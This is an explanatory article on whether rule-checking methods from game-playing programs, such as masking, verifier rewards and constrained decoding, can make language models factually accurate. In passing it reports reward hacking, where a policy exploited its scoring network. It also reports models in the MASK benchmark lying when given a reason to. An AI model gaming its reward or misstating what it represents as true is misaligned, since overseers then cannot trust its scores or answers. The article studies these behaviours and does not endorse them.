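# Verifiable constraints in training and the factual accuracy of language models

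## What would it mean to build truth into training?

A chess program and a language model can both be neural networks, one choosing a move and the other choosing the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. They differ in how reliably they follow rules. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, cannot play an illegal move. Its network assigns probabilities to 4,672 possible chess moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero before choosing (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

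Language models have no comparable guarantee about truth. A model can give a wrong birthday in the same fluent style as a right one, and nothing in the standard design stops it. This remains so for the best models of late 2026. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every single time, and the top score is 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. On AA-Omniscience, a harder test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy at 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. (The other 21% includes questions the model declined as well as those it got wrong.)

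Researchers who study verifiable constraints want to know how much of the method for training game-playing programs carries over to text. That depends on whether statements can be checked automatically for truth, as chess moves can be checked against the rules. The answer is likely to vary with the kind of statement. "17 × 24 = 408" is easy to check, and a birthday can be checked if somebody has the record, but there may be no automatic check for a claim about why a war broke out.

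### What next-token prediction rewards

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it reads a very large body of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training lowers this quantity, summed over the text:

loss = −log P(next token | all the tokens before it)

If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7, and if it gives 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. So the model lowers its loss by giving high probability to whatever the text contains. The formula has no term for truth, which affects the loss only to the extent that true continuations are also the common or predictable ones.

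Likely statements are often true, which is why pretrained models get so many facts right. But a model can assign a high probability to a false statement even when every sentence in its training text is true. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corpus in which "Brand A shoes are red" appears 1,000 times more often than "Brand B shoes are blue". The model can get a low loss by predicting "red" after "shoes are", whatever the brand. It will then describe Brand B's shoes as red, a falsehood that appears nowhere in the corpus.

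When the text does contain errors, prediction filters out some of them. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. He measured how much probability the correct solution received against all the wrong ones that his error generator could produce. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59%, and smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. When the errors instead followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any of the four sizes (43.5% to 48.8%, with the shortfall below 50% due to the length of the solutions). The correct solution did have an advantage over one false rule that was constructed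 differently, and these models are tiny by commercial standards. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that prediction alone will separate true from false, since many human misconceptions are consistent too.

Training a model to predict text can also lead it to represent truth internally without stating it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses a toy world where each training example contains two statements, which are randomly either both truthful or both corrupted. A model can predict the second statement better if it works out from the first whether the text is truthful or corrupted. But in a corrupted text, this means expecting the second statement to be corrupted too.

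### Accuracy, honesty and grounding

A check for truth has to compare a statement with something. A statement is factually accurate if it agrees with the facts, honest if it agrees with what the model itself represents as true, and grounded if it agrees with a supplied document, whether or not that document is correct.

An answer can be grounded in a source, or honest, and still be false. In *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) wrote paragraphs implying false claims like "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and asked models questions about them. If the paragraph puts the tower in Rome, the answer "Rome" is grounded but false, while "Paris" is true but ungrounded. Without the paragraph, a model that answered "Rome" because it had learned this in training would be honest but wrong. If the same model answered "Paris" because a user pressed it to, it would be accurate but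 dishonest.

These differences show up in measurements. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models neutral questions to establish what each one represented as true, then asked about the same things in situations that gave the models a reason to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and "what a model represents as true" here means only the answer it gives consistently when it has no incentive to answer differently. Even so, a gain in accuracy is clearly poor evidence of a gain in honesty.

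One model can also be more accurate than another but less grounded. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for models on hard questions answered from memory and on long answers that had to stick to a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 got 57% on the memory questions and 36% on the document task, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31% and 70%. Which matters more depends on the use. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a healthcare company that wants its chatbot to answer only from articles the company considers authoritative. For that company, grounding is the goal, and the chatbot's accuracy depends on the articles.

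An automatic check measures accuracy if it compares a statement with an answer key, and grounding if it compares the statement with a document. Neither kind of check measures honesty, because that would require comparing the statement with what the model represents as true.

### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

After pretraining, developers adjust the model, often with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The trained model is called the policy when viewed as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. For a language model, the actions are tokens, and the model usually receives a score once the answer is complete.

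For chatbots, that score long came mainly from a second network trained to imitate human preferences. A verifier is an alternative: a procedure that takes an output and returns a verdict on it. It can be a program that applies fixed rules, or another language model that reads evidence. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of openly released models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for training against such verdicts. Training looks for the policy that maximises the average, over prompts x and sampled answers y, of

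v(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here v is the verifier's score. In *Tulu 3* it is 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise; other work, such as *DéjàQ* (2026), uses 1 and 0. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is included because training a model to maximize one score can make it worse at everything else. In *Tulu 3*, models trained with a lower β moved further from the starting model, and their average results on other tests usually fell.

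Many reasoning models use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) to adjust the model during training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers to each question and scored them. They then subtracted the group's average from each score and divided the result by the spread of the scores. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Unlike the older method, PPO, GRPO doesn't need a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, to estimate how well an answer is going.

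If all 16 answers are wrong, however, every score equals the average, so the verifier's verdicts provide no training signal. GRPO can therefore reinforce a correct answer only if the model already produces it sometimes.

Mathematics and code came first because a program can easily check the answers, and the results are hard to dispute. The *Tulu 3* team chose two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and the harder MATH, along with instructions that a short program can check were followed. They left more complex verifiers to future work. For GSM8K, the verifier extracts the last number in the answer and compares it with the key. DeepSeek's team had its model put the final answer in a box, and ran the model's code against prepared test cases. The score did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound. During this training, the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American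 mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Guo and colleagues avoided using neural networks to score reasoning tasks because they had found that, in long training runs, the policy learns to exploit the scoring network, raising its score without doing the task better. They describe this problem, known as reward hacking, as still open for tasks such as writing, which no fixed rule can score.

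Factual answers can be checked in the same way as mathematical ones. The GSM8K verifier uses an answer key rather than doing any mathematics, and a quiz about capital cities can have a key too. Liu and colleagues say that factual knowledge is verifiable and that RLVR is an option for it. Their objection, which concerns pretraining, is that there are far too many facts to go through this way. I see a second difference between mathematics and facts that seems at least as important: a model that learns to solve one equation has probably learned something about the next, but learning one person's birthday doesn't help it with anyone else's.

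RLVR has side effects even where it works. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that, among other effects, models decline to answer less often and their confidence becomes a worse guide to whether they are right.

### Where a rule can act

A developer who has a rule and a way to check it can apply the rule to the training data, to the score during training, or to the model's output.

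Removing every false sentence from the training data would not be enough to make a language model truthful, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider a model pretrained on error-free text and use the probabilities it assigns to statements to classify them as valid or invalid. The model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the classifier's error rate. The classifier has little basis for judging facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

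The proof applies only to models that are fresh from pretraining and fit their data well. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, according to the paper, and later training can move a model partway toward that behavior. Filtering can't guarantee accuracy, but it may still help, since false text gives a model more errors to copy. Liu and colleagues also warn that changing the mix of the corpus can introduce new biases.

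A reward makes some outputs more likely than others without forbidding any. For RLVR, the best possible policy under the objective above multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(v/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Wrong answers have v = 0, so they keep some probability however good the verifier is, though in principle it could be very little. With the settings for the 70-billion-parameter *Tulu 3* model (a reward of 10 and a β of 0.7), the best possible policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.6 million.

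Actual training fell far short of that. The model barely moved from its starting point, and it solved 93.5% of the GSM8K test problems both before and after RLVR, perhaps because it had little room to improve. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. The model does not train on the test problems, so the reward can affect its answers to them only through what it generalises from the training problems.

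Rewards can be used before pretraining is over. Liu and colleagues took pretrained models with no further tuning, collected the wrong answers to which each model assigned the highest probability, and trained it to prefer the true answer to those. The accuracy of one model with 4 billion parameters rose from 13% to 38% on PopQA, a question set weighted towards obscure subjects. Continued training without the wrong answers raised it to 30%, so penalizing likely falsehoods helped, although the model still got most of the questions wrong.

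Of these measures, only a hard limit on the output reduces the probability of a violation to exactly zero whenever the program runs, however badly the network has learned. AlphaZero handles illegal moves this way. The method requires a checker that can determine whether each option is allowed before the program chooses one. In chess, the rules and the state of the game determine whether each move is legal, and Silver and colleagues gave their program complete and accurate information about both.

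## How do game-playing programs keep to legal moves?

A developer can make a program follow the rules of a game by masking, penalties or examples. Masking, which AlphaZero uses, sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. With penalties, the program can try illegal moves in training but loses points for them. With examples, it learns to imitate games in which nobody broke the rules. Masking needs a working rule-checker at every move, penalties need one only during training, and examples need none, provided the games are legal.

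### Masking four actions

A game-playing network gives each action a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(action i) = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all actions j

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through an example with four actions whose logits are all 1. Softmax gives each action a probability of 0.25. If the rules forbid the third action, the program replaces that action's logit with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying softmax. The exponential of that number is practically zero, so the probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33.

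The mask also changes what the network learns. Suppose the program takes the first action and earns a reward of 1. In the family of training methods known as policy gradient, the update raises the logit of the rewarded action in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own p. The four logits therefore move in these directions:

- without the mask: [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]
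- with the mask: [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]

The forbidden action's logit does not affect the masked probabilities, so no reward can change it.

Policy gradient methods can correctly train a network even when an outside program masks its illegal moves. The theorem behind these methods requires the probabilities that actually produced the choices to be a differentiable function of the network's parameters. Masking meets this condition because it leaves a legal action's logit unchanged and replaces an illegal action's logit with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. Which operation applies depends on the state of the game, not on the parameters. The update is therefore a correct policy gradient for the network and mask together, but not for the network alone, which matters if the mask is later removed.

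Huang and Ontañón also tried a version that used the mask to choose actions but ignored it when computing the updates. It often scored just as well, but its policy changed far more abruptly from one update to the next, and on the largest map they tried, training took more than twice as long to reach the target score.

### Masks and penalties compared

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The program, or agent, earned one point each time a worker picked up a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. A game lasted at most 200 steps. At each step the agent named a square on the map and gave an order to the unit there. Usually only two squares held a unit that it could command, so the chance of picking a valid one at random fell from 0.125 on a 4×4 map (2 in 16) to 0.0034 on a 24×24 map (2 in 576).

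The mask covered two parts of each order, the unit to command and the target to attack. Agents could still get other parts wrong, such as the direction of a harvest. The penalised agents had no mask and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. The scores below are averages over four training runs, each with a different random seed.

| Map | Trained and tested with mask | Best result with any penalty | Trained with mask, tested without | Invalid unit choices per game without the mask |
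|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 150 |

Penalties taught the agents to avoid invalid choices, but rarely taught them to harvest except on the smallest map. On the largest map, agents that lost 0.01 or 0.1 points per invalid action ended up making no invalid unit choices, but they scored only 0.5 and 0.25 respectively. A language model penalised for false statements can similarly avoid the penalty by declining to answer.

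The size of the penalty was also hard to get right. On the 4×4 map, agents scored a perfect 40 with a penalty of 0.01 but 0 with a penalty of 1, probably because they stopped exploring under the larger penalty. Masking has no penalty to tune, and masked agents found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time on every map. Penalised agents needed between 1.6% and 3.4% on the 10×10 map.

Harvesting is only a small part of the game. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up on full matches against opponents, compared a mask on only the type of order (move, harvest, attack and so on) with a mask on every part of the order. The partial mask made little difference, while the full one improved play considerably. The mask in the earlier study was also partial, but it covered the two choices with the most invalid options. A mask seems to help roughly as much as it shrinks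 the set of options, so it has to cover the choices where most errors occur. The best-known programs for commercial strategy games, AlphaStar for StarCraft II and OpenAI Five for Dota 2, also use masks. OpenAI Five had 1,837,080 possible actions, most of them invalid at any given moment.

### How training without a mask goes wrong

Unmasked agents struggle partly because of bad luck in exploration. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) identify another reason in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. An agent that learns to avoid an action where it is illegal also becomes less likely to take it where it is legal.

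Their main example is Craftax, a dungeon game with 43 actions, one of which is "descend". It works only on a staircase. Early in training the agent is nearly always somewhere else, where descending achieves nothing, and each update makes the action a little less likely. The same parameters produce the logits for every location, so the action also becomes less likely on staircases, which the agent has yet to reach. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that after T updates

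p(descend, on a staircase) ≤ e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K adds up the downward pushes from all T updates. The pushes are larger when the network represents staircases and other locations in similar ways. The proof assumes that these representations stay fixed during training, which is not true of a real network, but the experiments show the predicted collapse. The probability of descending on a staircase started at 1 in 43, or 0.023, and fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of play. With a mask it stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

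The strongest unmasked agents eventually came across enough staircases to relearn the action, and finished with an average score of 43.9, against 45.6 for masked ones. The near-zero scores in µRTS may therefore be partly due to the short training run of only 500,000 steps. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about enforcing rules through penalties. Language models also use the same parameters in every context, so penalising a statement where it is false might make it less likely where it is true, although nobody tested that here.

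### A mask enforces a rule without teaching it

The last two columns of the µRTS table show how agents trained with a mask played without it. On the largest map their score fell from 40 to about 17, and in a game of at most 200 steps they tried to command an invalid unit 150 times. They still did far better than the penalised agents, so they had learned how to harvest, but they hadn't learned which units they could command because the mask had always excluded the invalid ones.

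In Craftax, the score of Zabounidis and colleagues' masked agents fell from 45.6 to −0.9 without the mask. Scores also fell in a much simpler game, a corridor with doors to open. Nearly every method gets close to the maximum score of 1 in that game, but masked agents scored between 0.1 and 0.3 without their mask.

The zero gradient explains this. When an action is forbidden, its logit gets no training signal, so the network isn't trained to distinguish those states from ones where the action is allowed. Zabounidis and colleagues found that the network's internal activations in the two kinds of state had a correlation of about 0.8 or higher.

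To fix this, they kept the mask during training and added outputs that learn, as a separate task, to predict whether each action is currently valid. At test time these predictions, which were about 99% accurate, replaced the real mask, and the Craftax agents scored 43.2. Learning to predict validity also raised the score of agents that kept the real mask, from 45.6 to 48.8.

This shows that a network can learn a rule well enough to work without the checker later. But the correct answers for the extra task came from the same rules that produced the mask, so the developer still needed a perfect checker during training. A predicted mask also doesn't guarantee legal play, since it sometimes allows an illegal action or blocks a legal one.

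### How AlphaZero and MuZero use the rules

AlphaZero, designed by Silver and colleagues, always masks illegal moves, both when it chooses a move and throughout the search it runs beforehand. In training, each search consisted of 800 simulated lines of play branching out from the current position. At every position in this tree, the program uses the rules of the game to determine which moves are available, what the board looks like after each one, and whether the game is over and who has won.

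The rules also shaped the network's output. For chess, the output covered 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares: 56 in straight or diagonal lines, 8 knight moves and 9 for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. That gives 4,672 possible moves, of which about 30 are legal in a typical position. Without a mask to rule out illegal moves, a random choice would be legal less than 1% of the time.

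DeepMind's next program, MuZero, dropped most of this by replacing the simulator inside the search with a neural network, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). The network takes an internal representation of a position and a possible move, and produces a representation of the next position, which it uses to predict good moves and the likely winner. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go.

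Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as mastering the games without any knowledge of their rules, but it still uses one part of the rule-checker. At the root of the search tree, which is the actual position on the board, the game supplies the list of legal moves and MuZero masks the others, so it can't play an illegal move either. MuZero doesn't use a mask deeper in the tree, where the positions are imaginary. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that it isn't needed there because the network "rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur" in its training games.

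MuZero's network learns legality from its training target, even though a mask by itself is not supposed to teach anything. The target is the share of the search that went to each move, and the mask at the root keeps that share at zero for illegal moves. Probabilities must sum to one, so as the network gives more probability to the moves the search favours, it gives less to all the others, including illegal ones. The mask also keeps illegal moves out of the games that the network learns to imitate.

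MuZero doesn't learn legality perfectly. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small versions of MuZero on several games, along with a decoder that turns the network's internal representations back into pictures of the board. In Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, the search tree contained invalid positions. In one, a player had put a stone on an occupied point. In another, White had completed a row of five after Black had already won. The decoded boards were blurry in these places, which suggests that the network had learned little about how such positions would look. Positions beyond the end of the game became more common as the end approached and as the search grew larger.

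These errors did little harm in board games. The predicted winner stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game, and the search averages many predictions, so some of the errors cancel out. In Go and Gomoku, larger searches still produced stronger play. In two of the three Atari video games, where the network's predictions were less accurate, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations. However inaccurate the search became in Gomoku, the mask at the root kept the actual move legal. An illegal move considered during the search only wastes some computation, but a language model's errors reach the reader unless something checks them first.

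### Learning the rules from legal games alone

Some networks have no mask and learn only from examples. OthelloGPT is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained on 20 million games of Othello. In this board game, players take turns placing discs on empty squares to trap a line of the opponent's discs. The training games consisted of random legal moves, and the network learned to predict each move from the ones before it, as a language model predicts the next token. Nobody gave it the rules, but *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

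If each move had an independent 99% chance of being legal, only about 55% of 60-move games would be legal from start to finish. Errors also become more common as a game goes on. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games, was low at first and rose to 7.1% by the 58th move. They also trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activations, and these could accurately separate legal moves from illegal ones. So the network gives some probability to illegal moves even though it contains a good deal of information about which moves are legal.

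Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on more than 500 million chess positions, each labelled with the best move according to the engine Stockfish. They did not filter illegal moves out of the model's output, but every move it chose was legal on 2,000 positions of the kind it had trained on.

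They then tested it on kinds of positions they had removed from the training data. On boards with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, 97.2% of its moves were legal. From the shuffled starting positions of Chess960, a chess variant, the figure was 96.5%. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it fell to 90.2%. These rates are high for positions unlike any in training, which suggests that the network learned something close to the real rules. But a masked program would have scored 100% on all of them, and the network's perfect score on familiar positions did not indicate how often it would fail on the others.

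What the examples leave out matters as well. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on a version of OthelloGPT trained on real championship games. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games did not break down in this way. Championship players avoid bad moves, so many legal moves and positions rarely appear in their games, and the network apparently learned the habits of good players instead of the rules. (There are also far fewer championship games to learn from, which may account for part of the difference.)

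### Why this does not carry over to truth in text

OthelloGPT and MuZero could learn legality from examples because a program had generated or filtered every game, so every game they learned from was legal. Text from the web has not been filtered this way, so a model that learns to imitate it also learns to imitate its falsehoods.

A further experiment by Krestnikov, with different false rules, shows how much the training data matters. When all the solutions in the data were correct, the model with 86 million parameters assigned 99.7% of the probability to the correct answer, which resembles OthelloGPT's record on legal moves. When half the solutions followed a false rule, that share fell to between 51% and 56%, depending on the rule. The network and the problems were the same, so the difference came from the data.

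Larger models are also vulnerable to false text. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) added false documents to the training data of eight models and tested them on the affected facts. At the reported dose, the models chose the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, however, false training raised the rate of choices based on the false answer by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over truthful training. Factual accuracy concerns a model's answers, which false documents can evidently change far more than its decisions.

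Removing the false documents would help, but text would still differ from the random Othello games. Millions of random games include practically every kind of legal move, so a kind of move that never occurs is almost certainly illegal. But a sentence's absence from a body of text is very weak evidence about whether it is true. Most people's birthdays appear in no text that a model could read, and the model has no rule for working them out. Even a corpus with no errors would be more like the championship games than the random ones, because it would leave out many true statements, just as the championship games leave out many legal moves.

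## Can a language model's output be masked in the same way?

A developer who cannot remove every falsehood from the training text can still restrict the model's output. Constrained decoding applies action masking to a language model's next token. Developers use it mainly to make output fit a format that other software can read, and it does this as reliably as AlphaZero's mask enforces legal moves. To enforce truth this way, a program would have to determine at each token which continuations are true.

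### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes by drawing one token after another until it draws one that ends the text. Ma and Hu (2025), in *Logically Constrained Decoding*, set out the constrained version. It adds a parser, which is a program that keeps track of how the text so far fits the rules:

1. The network gives each possible next token a probability, as usual.
2. The parser lists the tokens that the rules allow next.
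3. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.
4. The program draws a token and adds it to the text.
5. The parser updates its record, and the loop repeats.

Suppose the rules require a date in the form 2026-12-05. Once the text reads "2026-1", the parser allows only 0, 1 or 2, because the month must be 10, 11 or 12. The network stays the same and runs only once per token, so the method adds little computation if the parser is fast.

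The parser has to look ahead and allow a token only if some acceptable text begins with everything written so far plus that token. Otherwise the model could reach a point where every next token breaks a rule. Standard algorithms can make this check for any format that a grammar describes. For richer rules, as Ma and Hu point out, it is not obvious that a program can compute the list of allowed tokens.

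### A mask can favour the wrong valid answer

Masking guarantees a valid output, but it can distort the relative probabilities of the valid outputs. Suppose a form has a field for country of birth, and the grammar accepts only names of countries. Without the mask, the model would write "New York" with probability 0.63, "Australia" with 0.30 and "New Zealand" with 0.07. The word "New" can begin a country's name, so the mask allows it at its full probability of 0.70. The mask then blocks "York", which leaves only "Zealand". The constrained model therefore answers "New Zealand" 70% of the time, although the unconstrained model was more than four times as likely to answer "Australia" as "New Zealand".

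Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, describe what a faithful method should produce instead. It should drop the invalid outputs from the model's own distribution and rescale the rest:

target probability of a valid output w = P(w) / sum of P(w′) over all valid outputs w′

In the example, the valid outputs have a total probability of 0.37, so the target is 81% for Australia and 19% for New Zealand. To reach this target token by token, the program would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would finish with a valid output if it continued without masking. That chance is 1 after "Australia" but only 0.1 after "New". Ordinary masking doesn't account for this difference because it only checks whether a valid ending exists.

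The simplest remedy is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and the program discards outputs until one is valid. The results follow the target exactly, but getting one can take a very long time. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write test scripts for the database program SQLite, only 2 of 500 attempts fitted their grammar. An earlier method called ASAp uses previous failures to estimate the chance of a valid ending, and corrects the probabilities accordingly. It can need thousands of samples, and after 100 samples on the SQLite task it was further from the target than ordinary masking.

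Their own method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts from one valid output and repeatedly considers replacing it. The program takes an output w, cuts it at a random point and uses masked decoding to write a new ending, which produces another valid output w′. It switches to w′ with probability

min(1, [P(w′) × q(w given w′)] / [P(w) × q(w′ given w)])

where q is the probability of proposing one output when the program currently holds the other. The sum over all valid outputs, which would usually be impossible to compute, cancels out of this ratio. In the country example, if the program rewrites the whole answer each time, it always accepts a switch from New Zealand to Australia but accepts the reverse switch only one time in ten. Over many steps this leads to the target of 81% and 19%.

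On one set of programming problems, ten such steps reduced the distance from the target (measured by KL divergence) by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1, depending on how the program chose where to cut. A bug-finding tool that started from masked SQLite scripts reached 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code within an hour, compared with 33.7% when it started from scripts made with the best version of MCMC. These results come from a single model.

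But even perfect sampling only reproduces the model's relative probabilities for the valid outputs. If the person in the example was born in Fiji, all of these methods will still usually produce "Australia".

### Masked chess moves and masked proof steps

A mask can enforce more than grammar if a program can track the relevant facts. For chess, Ma and Hu replaced the parser with a program that stores the position on the board. At each step, the program works out the legal moves and allows only tokens that can still lead to one of them. For example, if the only legal knight moves are Nf3 and Nc3, the model can write only "f" or "c" after "N".

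Nine open models, with between about 4 and 32 billion parameters, played against the chess engine Stockfish. At each of five difficulty levels, each model played 20 games with the mask and another 20 without it, for a total of 900 games per condition.

| How the game ended | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| The language model attempted an illegal move | 897 | 0 |
| The language model lost by checkmate | 3 | 898 |
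| Draw | 0 | 2 |

Without the mask, the models made about five moves on average before attempting an illegal one. The mask kept their moves legal, but they still lost almost every game. They might have played somewhat better if the experiment had allowed written reasoning and more than ten tokens per move. But legality is a much lower standard than good play. A mask for truth would have a similar limit, because a response can consist entirely of true statements and still not answer the question.

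The results were very different when Ma and Hu masked the steps of a logical proof. They used a rule called resolution, which combines two clauses into a new one. A clause is a list of statements, at least one of which must be true. From "A or x" and "B or not-x", the rule derives "A or B". From "x" and "not-x", it derives an empty clause, a contradiction showing that the starting assumptions cannot all be true. The checking program kept a list of the clauses already assumed or proved, and allowed the model to write only clauses that followed from two of them.

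The test was to prove that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes (the pigeonhole problem). With two holes, every masked model produced a correct proof in all 50 attempts, while no unmasked model produced one in 50 attempts. In an informal trial without a mask, ChatGPT-5 proved the two-hole case. With three holes, it wrote 74 sound steps and then wrongly stated that it had reached a contradiction.

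The mask produced perfect proofs but didn't prevent losses at chess because a legal chess move can ruin a good position, whereas a legal step in a proof is a true consequence of the assumptions and can't undo earlier progress. Resolution is also complete, meaning that if the assumptions contradict each other, the rule can always derive the contradiction. There are only finitely many clauses to derive, so a program that keeps adding new ones will eventually reach the contradiction, even if it picks them at random.

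Finishing a proof may take far too long, however. The number of possible next steps grows with the list of proved clauses, and in the three-hole problem it became too large for the masked models to finish. Ma and Hu then made the program end each clause as soon as it was legal, and a model with 7 billion parameters completed the proof. The model still slowed from 24.7 tokens per second on a proof of 126 clauses to 5.5 on one of 627.

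### Does a constraint get in the way of reasoning?

A developer can also put the list of legal moves in the prompt and leave the model free to choose. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, gave models 1,000 chess positions with and without such a list. They measured how often the chosen move was legal and how often it was one of the three best moves according to Stockfish. Some of their results, in percent:

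| Model | Legal, no list | Legal, with list | Top three, no list | Top three, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8 | 96.2 | 2.1 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 23.7 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6 | 97.5 | 29.3 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 99.4 | 40.5 | 37.6 |
| o3 | 98.0 | 99.6 | 62.0 | 58.7 |

The list made every model more likely to play a legal move, but most still played some illegal ones because a list in the prompt does not block them. Most models also found a top move more often with the list, though GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did so slightly less often.

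Liu and colleagues found that models often stopped analysing the position when given the list. In one example, a larger Qwen3 model with the list immediately answered with a pawn move. Without the list, it compared five candidate moves and brought out a bishop, which the researchers considered the better choice. They observed this in models without built-in reasoning, so it may not explain the small drops for o3 and Gemini.

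A true mask can cause similar trouble. Ma and Hu cite work by Banerjee and colleagues, who found that strict constraints can reduce a model's ability to reason. The remedy was to let the model write freely and constrain only clearly marked parts of the output. For factual text, the model could then consider false statements while it reasons, and the mask would apply only to the final answer.

Another option is to check the finished answer and ask for a new one if it fails. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tried this on chess puzzles with RedPajama, a general 3-billion-parameter language model. On a single attempt, the model produced a legal move in 19.3% of positions. With ten attempts, it produced at least one legal move in 50.8% of positions, and in 95.3% when it also received the reason each move was rejected. The share of positions where it found the best move rose from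 1.2% to 21.2%, but in that test it received feedback from Stockfish, a chess engine, whenever its move wasn't good enough.

Unlike a mask, a retry loop can run out of attempts without producing a legal move. But it only has to check complete answers, which is a big advantage for factual claims because the first half of a sentence is rarely true or false by itself.

### Checking a chess move and checking its explanation

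Even in chess, a rule-based checker can check only part of what a language model might write. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) introduced QUEEN, a 4-billion-parameter model that combines a chess network with a small language model. Each answer contains a recommended move, the line of play it expects, and an explanation in English.

Stockfish can check the move and the line of play. A move counts as a mistake if it lowers the expected win rate by 10% or more. On 1,000 positions from human games, 97.1% of QUEEN's recommended moves were free of mistakes, compared with 86.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, a far larger model. QUEEN's estimated rating was 2697, against 2071 for Sol and 2730 for the median grandmaster on the chess site Lichess.

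Stockfish can't check the English prose, so Bhaskar and colleagues had Sol grade it from 1 to 5. One of the grades was for conceptual coherence, which covers whether an explanation uses chess concepts correctly and avoids hallucinations. QUEEN averaged 2.76, below Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3.30 and Sol itself at 3.61. QUEEN therefore chose better moves than the larger models but explained them less accurately. (Sol was grading its own explanations along with the others, which might have raised its score.)

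The training method probably contributed to this. In each of seven rounds, QUEEN explained the positions that could arise from its candidate moves, and another language model merged these texts into an explanation of the original position. The team discarded a merged explanation if Stockfish showed that its line of play was illegal or worse than the one QUEEN had first proposed. They had no such filter for the prose, so an explanation could mention a nonexistent fork and stay in the training data as long as its moves were good. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that hallucinated patterns may have spread in this way.

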